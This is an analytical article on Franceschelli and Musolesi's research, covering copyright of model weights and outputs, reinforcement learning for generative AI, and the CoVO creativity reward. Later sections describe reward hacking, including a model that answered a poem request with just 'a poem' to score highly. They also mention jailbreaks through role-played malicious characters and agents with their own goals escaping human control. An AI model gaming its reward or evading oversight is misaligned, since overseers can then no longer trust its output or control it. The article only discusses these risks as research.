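Permission to copy works for analysis does not necessarily include permission to keep them inside a model. The 2022 paper argues that this problem is exceptional, because weights are usually just numbers and reproduce a work only if the model has learned to imitate its training data too closely. It recommends testing for accidental plagiarism and designing models to diverge from their data, which it says also lowers the legal risk.

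Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, go much further. They regard training as a compression algorithm, the weights as the compressed file, and the prompt as the key that retrieves a work from it. The mathematics gives them a good starting point. Training adjusts the weights **W** to minimise the loss

L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens; **W**),

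where the sum runs over the tokens of the training texts. With logarithms to base 2, each token adds its surprisal in bits, and the total is what an ideal compression program would need to store those texts if it could consult the model. A token with a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits, so a model that predicts better also compresses better.

To show that models memorise, the authors use a sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. A model that had learned only what English words mean should assign each next word a low probability. The authors gave Meta's Llama 3 70B an opening quotation mark and the word "Colorless". It assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and each later word a probability above 0.9. The model would produce the whole sentence from that first word at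 least one time in seven.

The test is convincing for this sentence but provides little evidence about ordinary training text. Chomsky's example appears in many textbooks and articles, so the model was trained on it many times, and the quotation mark signalled that a quotation would follow. A better test would compare sentences that occurred once in the training data with similar sentences that never did.

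The authors also calculate how far the model compresses its data. The calculation is simple, although the paper prints both totals a million times too large:

| | Number | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 17 | 2.55 × 10¹⁴ |
| Weights | 70 billion | 16 | 1.12 × 10¹² |

The ratio is about 228 to 1, and higher still for smaller models, where they call it astonishing. But it can also count against their thesis, because it leaves 0.07 bits of weights for each token of training text. English probably needs at least a few bits per token, even with the best possible compression. At 3 bits per token, the weights could hold at most 2.5% of the training text word for word, even if they held nothing else, so most of the text can survive only as general patterns.

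However, 2.5% of 15 trillion tokens would fill more than three million books, so a model could memorise a great many works without retaining most of its training data. Franceschelli and colleagues acknowledge that some works can be reproduced almost exactly, while others lose too much to be recognisable.

They conclude that the weights contain a copy of the original if what the model can reconstruct differs from it only insubstantially, and otherwise a derivative work, which is a new work based on an earlier one, like a translation. They think "derivative work" is the better description in most cases. On that view, each output is a derivative work of the weights, and so of the training data. The mining exceptions cover training but not generating outputs, so generating anything would require authorisation from the rightsholders, who could ask for payment. The same would hold for a second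 model trained on the first one's outputs.

This argument is too broad. A translation is a derivative work because it carries over the original's plot, characters and order of events. If a model has kept only patterns common to thousands of novels, it contains no particular novel's expression, and a limerick it writes about a dishwasher adapts none of them. An output can depend causally on a work without being based on it in the legal sense. Chhabria had already rejected both halves of the theory under US law early in *Kadrey*, in November 2023. He called the claim that the model itself was an adaptation of the authors' books "nonsensical", and held that an output infringes only if it is similar to a protected work. The 2024 paper is mainly about European law, but it doesn't explain why an adaptation there should require less similarity.

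Its narrower claim, that weights can contain copies of works the model has memorised, has found more support in court. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT repeated in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, and that this was a reproduction even though the weights were only numbers. It also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because that exception permits copying for analysis, not lasting storage of works in a model.

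A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

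The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with the view that a model's weights copy only the works they have memorised. In the Munich case, a model had reproduced lyrics nearly intact, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model before it contained no photographs. Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote something close to this view in 2022. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it, and the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

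### Who should own the output

In their 2022 paper, Franceschelli and Musolesi describe existing law on the ownership of generated works and propose a sharply different approach. Under existing law, they say, a person who uses a model as a tool and shapes the result is its author. Someone who only selects the best outputs according to their own taste arguably is too. Nobody owns a work made entirely by the machine, because European law requires a work to reflect its author's personality and US law requires some human creativity.

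They propose that the user should own the economic rights to such works, even without having contributed anything creative. They offer several routes to this conclusion. One treats the machine like an employee, whose employer owns the software that he or she writes at work. Another works by elimination:

1. Somebody should own machine-made works, because ownership gives people a reason to publish them.
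2. The candidates are the programmer, the person who made the necessary arrangements (for example, by giving the machine instructions or information) and the user who runs it.
3. The programmer creates only the potential for a work. Giving the programmer the rights would be like giving a painter's copyright to the painter's teacher.
4. It is often impossible to say who made the necessary arrangements.
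5. The user remains, and there is no particular objection to the user.

They illustrate the fourth step with Botnik, a website whose keyboard suggests words in the style of a chosen writer, initially John Keats. If a visitor makes a poem by always clicking the first suggestion, the clicks seem too trivial to count as the necessary arrangements. Whoever loaded Keats's poems and trained the network did more, but had no part in making this particular text, which would not exist without the visitor's clicks.

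The example also creates a difficulty for the fifth step. If clicking is too trivial to count as arranging a work, it is odd that clicking should be enough to own one. Franceschelli and Musolesi can answer that the right is an incentive to publish the poem, not a reward for creating it. Their argument then depends entirely on the first step, which excludes the possibility that nobody should own the work.

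The paper gives a fair account of the case for leaving machine-made works in the public domain, which requires no new law and keeps copyright centred on people. This also fits the idea that an author has something to convey, which is hard to say of anyone when nobody could predict the output. The paper replies that copyright has always adapted to new technology, and that without protection people will publish less or lie about how they made a work. It also dismisses the worry that protection would encourage a lot of mediocre art, arguing that good human work would then stand out more easily. If machine-made works were free, it argues, clients might choose them even when human ones were better.

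The point about lying is a good one, since a buyer often can't tell who wrote a text. The incentive argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. People need little encouragement to generate a poem when it takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing, and a user could claim rights in thousands of them in an afternoon. The argument about price is also doubtful, because the owners of machine-made works can still charge less than a human illustrator.

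Who owns generated code can depend on whether one applies the paper's proposal or existing law. In 2022 Copilot's users had to test and complete what it wrote, so the paper treats them as authors in the ordinary way. Coding agents now do much of the testing themselves. The paper anticipated this and would still give the rights to the user, as the agent's employer, but under the law as the paper describes it, code without a human contribution belongs to nobody. The paper advises developers to state in their terms of service who owns the output. Such terms can settle ownership between a company and its customers, but they cannot create a copyright the law does not recognise.

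American law has since become firmer. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his machine as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this argument because he had raised it too late. The ruling therefore leaves open how much a user must contribute to count as the author. The US Copyright Office had already concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control.

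Britain took a different approach in 1988. Under section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. This gives an owner to works that no human created, as Franceschelli and Musolesi want, but it chooses that owner by the test they reject in the Botnik example. The rule may not last, because in December 2024 the British government proposed removing this protection unless a consultation produced evidence that it was useful.

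## Reinforcement learning for generative AI, and his views on AI risks

In their copyright paper, Franceschelli and Musolesi advised developers to build models that diverge from their training data, but ordinary training teaches them to imitate it. Much of Franceschelli's technical work is on reinforcement learning as a way to change this. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) surveys how researchers have applied reinforcement learning to text, music, pictures and molecules.

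### Writing as a series of actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

A language model fits this scheme easily. The model is the agent, the prompt and the unfinished text are the state, and the next token is the action. The model's next-token probabilities are already a policy, so the developer only has to supply a reward, usually given when the text is complete. In the moon example, "The moon is a silver" is the state and "sleeve" is a possible action. If the finished line earns an above-average reward, training makes "sleeve" and the other tokens in the line more probable in their positions.

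Reinforcement learning is attractive mainly because almost anything can serve as a reward. Ordinary training needs a measure of error that varies smoothly with the model's weights, so that a program can calculate which way to adjust each one. Whether code passes its tests doesn't vary smoothly, but it can still serve as a reward.

### Three uses of a reward

The survey groups the research by the purpose of the reward. The most basic purpose is to imitate a domain, as in SeqGAN (2017), which adapts the generative adversarial network to text. The discriminator, the network that distinguishes generated works from real ones, can score a text only once it is finished, which makes the usual training method unsuitable. SeqGAN instead uses the discriminator's score as a reward, so when a poem passes as real, every word choice in it becomes more likely.

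A single score for a whole poem gives little information about which words were good. The vocabulary is also so large that an untrained model would almost never produce a sentence by chance. Developers therefore start from a model that has already learned to predict text, but Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that this can prevent exploration. The model mostly tries tokens that already have a high probability, and training may only redistribute probability among them.

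Reinforcement learning can also train a model to maximise a measurable score. Researchers train translation systems to predict the next word but often judge them by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. In 2016, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used such scores as the reward. Their system, MIXER, began with ordinary training and gradually gave the reward more influence. Chemists have used the same approach to design molecules. A model can write a molecule as a string of symbols, and it is rewarded when the molecule has properties such as solubility.

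Helpfulness and good taste have no formula, so the remaining systems learn the reward from people. InstructGPT (2022) used the procedure of demonstrations, rankings and a reward model to make GPT-3 follow instructions. It also included a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model:

total reward = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

If training raises the probability of an answer from 0.05 to 0.5, the ratio is 10 and the penalty is β ln 10, or about 2.3β. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty keeps the text coherent but also discourages originality.

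### What can go wrong with a reward

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A translation model trained to maximize its BLEU score may learn phrases that raise the score without improving the translation, and the problem can't be detected with BLEU. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that such a system must be evaluated with a new measure, and that some gap between the training goal and the test may be unavoidable.

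Human feedback is expensive, and the people who give it may be careless, biased or unrepresentative of the eventual users. They also disagree, and a single reward function can let the majority's views crowd out everyone else's. One alternative is feedback from another AI model, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles. But a learned reward can still score unfamiliar answers wrongly, and the model being trained may then exploit the error, which researchers call reward hacking.

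Users can also get around the training with prompts called jailbreaks, for example by asking the model to play a malicious character. According to the survey, aligned models are more prone to this than unaligned ones, because learning a behaviour also teaches its opposite. That explanation is a conjecture from a 2023 blog post, and the comparison is odd because users don't need a jailbreak if a model never learned to refuse.

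In their closing discussion, Franceschelli and Musolesi list robustness to jailbreaks as an open problem. They also want researchers to combine generative AI with methods for several interacting agents and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour.

Since then, rewards for verifiably correct answers have become much more important. The survey already included an early example, CodeRL, which rewarded a model for code that passed its tests. A common newer algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results:

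advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one attempt in four is correct, training makes that attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If all four fail, none is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. Rewarding correct answers doesn't help with poems, which have no correct answer. Where there is one, this reward is harder to game than BLEU, although a model can still reach the right number by faulty steps.

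### A reward for creativity

One system in the survey learned to write haiku from human ratings that covered creativity as well as form and relevance. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a reward that needs no raters. They call it CoVO, short for "context-based value and originality". For a request *z* and an answer *x*, the score is

s(z, x) = λᵥ log p(z | x) − λₒ log p(x | z)

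The first term stands for value. It is high if the request is probable given only the answer, as a reader of a proper sonnet could guess that someone had asked for one. The second term is the surprisal of the answer, which stands for originality. The weights λᵥ and λₒ set the balance between the two, and all the main experiments set both to 1. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the probabilities, so an answer counts as original if that model would rarely generate it, whether or not a person has written it before.

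Suppose the request is "Describe the moon in a phrase". The numbers below are invented. They are in bits per token because the paper averages each term over the length of the text.

| Answer | Value | Originality | Score | Rescaled value | Rescaled originality | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a silver coin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a nightlight for burglars | −2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
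| nine plinth vex of | −8 | 12 | 4 | −6 | 7 | 1 |

Under the basic score, the nonsense scores higher than the burglars. It loses value because nobody could guess the request from it, but it gains even more for being improbable. The paper's main remedy is to divide each token's probability by that of the likeliest token at the same point. In the middle of nonsense, even the likeliest token tends to be improbable. If its probability is only 1/32, rescaling lowers the originality from 12 bits to 7, and the burglars score higher. When Franceschelli and Musolesi left this step out, the poems tended to become less grammatical and more repetitive.

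Rescaling does not guarantee the right winner, since a still less probable string of words could come out ahead. The underlying formula offers surprisingly little protection. By Bayes' theorem, when both weights are 1,

log p(z | x) − log p(x | z) = log p(z) − log p(x).

The request is the same for every answer, so only the last term matters, and the score favours improbable texts regardless of their relevance. The paper acknowledges that equal weights amount to maximising the text's surprisal, but it doesn't discuss what this means for noise. The value term helps in practice because the working score departs from the exact formula through averaging, rescaling and an approximate estimate of p(z | x). A larger λᵥ would give relevance some weight in the formula itself.

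Training provides further protection because the model earns rewards only for answers it produces, and it rarely produces pure noise. The KL penalty also keeps it close to the original model. Without that penalty, one model answered a request for a poem with just the words "a poem", which earned one of the highest scores. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that using both terms together with the penalty prevented most such failures.

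### What the experiments found

For the poetry test, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared the models' output with about 84,000 public-domain poems. Before the CoVO training, Llama 3 8B answered a request for a happy sonnet with Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow", almost word for word. Its longest match with an existing poem was 149 tokens. Training with CoVO cut this to 8 tokens, or 16 with the KL penalty. But the share of poems that followed the required line structure fell from 36% to 8%, or to 30% with the penalty. A smaller Qwen model had copied very little even before training.

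The gains in mathematics were tiny. When the researchers combined CoVO with a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose from 77.96% to 78.33% on school problems and from 33.55% to 33.76% on harder ones. That is about five more correct answers out of 1,319 and ten more out of 4,546. Variety in wording increased by 1% to 2%, while a measure of variety in meaning barely changed.

The most impressive results are on NoveltyBench, which asks a model for ten answers to the same prompt and counts how many are really different. A small Llama model's average count rose from 4.3 to 8.7 with no loss of quality. With the KL penalty, it rose to 7.1 and quality improved. The examples are less impressive. When asked to name a Spanish-speaking country, the original model named three countries and scored three. The retrained model scored seven but named only four countries, mostly varying the sentences around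 them. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that the effect is clearest in the form of the answers.

CoVO therefore seems good at stopping a model from repeating itself or copying a poem, but there is little sign that it helps the model produce new ideas, let alone transform a style. The paper has no human ratings of creativity and leaves the question of whether the score agrees with people's judgments to future work.

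Franceschelli has also tried to get more creative text without changing a model's weights. DiffSampling sorts the possible next tokens by probability and uses the largest drop between neighbours to decide which ones to exclude. Creative Beam Search generates several deliberately different answers and has the model select the most creative one. He reports that 31 graduate students preferred the selected answer in 45% of comparisons with ordinary output, and preferred the ordinary output in 29%.

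### Jobs, authors and honesty

Franceschelli and Musolesi expected in 2023 that language models would do more good than harm. They thought writers could use them to brainstorm, adapt a text for new audiences or fill in a scene, and scientists to generate hypotheses.

They also warned that some jobs in professional writing might disappear, and that people could use a model to exploit an author's ideas cheaply without infringing copyright. People could also pass off generated text as their own to deceive readers, cheat in exams or pad their publication records. They mentioned watermarks and usage policies as ways to limit the harm.

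They concluded that models might change the roles of writers and journalists but would not replace them. They argued that models could not check their facts, repeated biases from the training data and needed skilled prompting. These points were reasonable for the models of 2023 but are a weak basis for a lasting prediction. An agent can now look up a claim and revise its draft, as Franceschelli and Musolesi describe in their 2026 paper. In the abstract of his 2025 thesis, Franceschelli wrote that generative models were "not only complementing but also replacing" human creative abilities.

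### Losing control

In his thesis, Franceschelli also considers how people lose control when they rely on AI. He distinguishes being influenced by a system, delegating to it and creating something with it. An editor who asks ChatGPT for an article and publishes it unread has delegated the decision. Franceschelli argues that this editor has given up control but is still responsible for the article, because the model cannot be. A musician who tries out a generated arrangement and reworks the song around it keeps control. He recommends research that makes AI decisions easier to understand, so that users know what they are approving. He did not expect models to form their own goals in the near term.

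In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss the possible consequences of such goals in more detail. They support work on functionalist creativity, which concerns only the output, but are wary of filling the gaps in motivation and learning. A reward for curiosity seems useful to them because it encourages an agent to try several strategies. But they warn that an agent with real intrinsic motivation, which chose tasks for its own enjoyment, might prefer something useless or far from what its users wanted, and that this could allow it to escape human control. They also welcome agents that learn a user's preferences over time, but add that an agent that set its own goals and wrote its own reward functions might diverge too far to be a useful tool.

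This argument leaves out why an agent would resist human control and how it would be able to escape it. An agent that ignores a request in order to write limericks is a nuisance, but its owner can switch it off.

The danger also probably doesn't require real motivation. The model that wrote "a poem" had only a badly specified reward and found an answer that scored well, and a more capable agent could do much more harm in the same way. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that increasingly autonomous agents may reduce direct human control even when they only pursue goals by optimisation, which makes it hard to treat functionalist creativity as the safe kind.

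### Would more creative machines replace fewer people?

In their 2026 paper, Franceschelli and Musolesi defend functionalist creativity partly by arguing that a system that imitates people is a cheap way to get results people already produce, while one that diverges from them offers something different. Its outputs could exist alongside human work and give artists and researchers new material. They point out that figurative painting survived the arrival of abstract art, and that Euclidean geometry is still the most widely studied kind.

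These examples show that old styles survive, but not that people keep their jobs. Whether a machine's work replaces a person's depends on what the buyer needs it for. A magazine that needs one cover illustration will not commission a second because the generated one is highly original, and if anything, that originality removes a reason to hire the illustrator.

In a 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Franceschelli wrote that more creative models should take less from authors' ideas but "might hurt the market of human-generated works". The full paper, from the same year, also suggested that generated works might pose no real threat because they were less creative than human ones. If that is right, making them more creative would increase the threat.

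The claim is more convincing where one discovery creates work for others. A strange new proof gives mathematicians something to study, as the Unique Games proof gave Dana Moshkovitz weeks of work, and any number of painters can take up a new style. Commissioned writing and illustration are different, because the client usually needs only one piece. The paper offers no data on earnings or employment to show which effect is larger, and elsewhere it accepts that agents could displace people in art, research and invention. It also describes a psychological risk, since many people get part of their identity and sense of meaning from making things and may feel diminished if machines take over that role.

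### Catastrophic risk and pauses

The 2023 and 2026 papers on creativity take no position on whether AI could cause human extinction or whether governments should pause its development. Their closest comment is the remark about agents escaping human control. The news page on Franceschelli's website, which runs to April 2025, lists interviews about copyright, opt-outs and chatbots' creativity, but nothing about catastrophic risk. His policy proposals mostly concern copyright. On the wider future of creative AI, he and Musolesi call for legal, ethical and scientific discussion of which kinds of creativity to pursue and how to keep people at the centre of creative work.
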